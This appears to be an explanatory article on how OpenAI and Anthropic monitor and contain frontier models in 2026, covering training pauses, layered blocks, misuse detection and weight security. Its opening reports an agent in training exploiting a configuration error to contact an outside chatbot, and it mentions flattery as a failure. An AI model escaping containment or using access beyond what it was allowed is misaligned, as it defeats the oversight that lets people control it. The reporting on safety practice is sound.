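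Monitoring has caught a failure of containment. On September 20, 2026, an agent in training exploited a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, 日本時事新聞 reports, but the run continued for hours before OpenAI stopped it. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added blocks in two independent layers. It also has a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

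The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI has delayed some releases, including GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its own safety standards. Outside testers examine both OpenAI's most capable models and their protections against misuse.

After release, AI agents and human reviewers search for accounts involved in cyberattacks, work on biological weapons or attempts to copy the model. They can combine evidence from several accounts, which a filter that checks a single conversation can't do. OpenAI also gives vetted security experts and life scientists access to stronger capabilities, much as Anthropic does with Mythos 5.

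For ordinary bad answers, such as flattery or a missing safety warning, OpenAI's scheme depends mostly on how the company trains the model and whether it tests for such answers before release.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, draws a similar distinction between risks in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that the risk of misuse depends on developers' safeguards and how they test them, and that the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can see its internal workings, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong.

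In November 2026, work on both kinds of fix was delaying new models at Anthropic. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei says the company has paused general release of new frontier models until it can improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Wrappers are therefore not always the quick option, although OpenAI could change a prompt in one night.

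Anthropic also delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, says the main reasons were to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. The two reasons are connected because a thief who copied the weights would get the model without its classifiers or monitors, leaving only what Anthropic had trained into it to hinder misuse.
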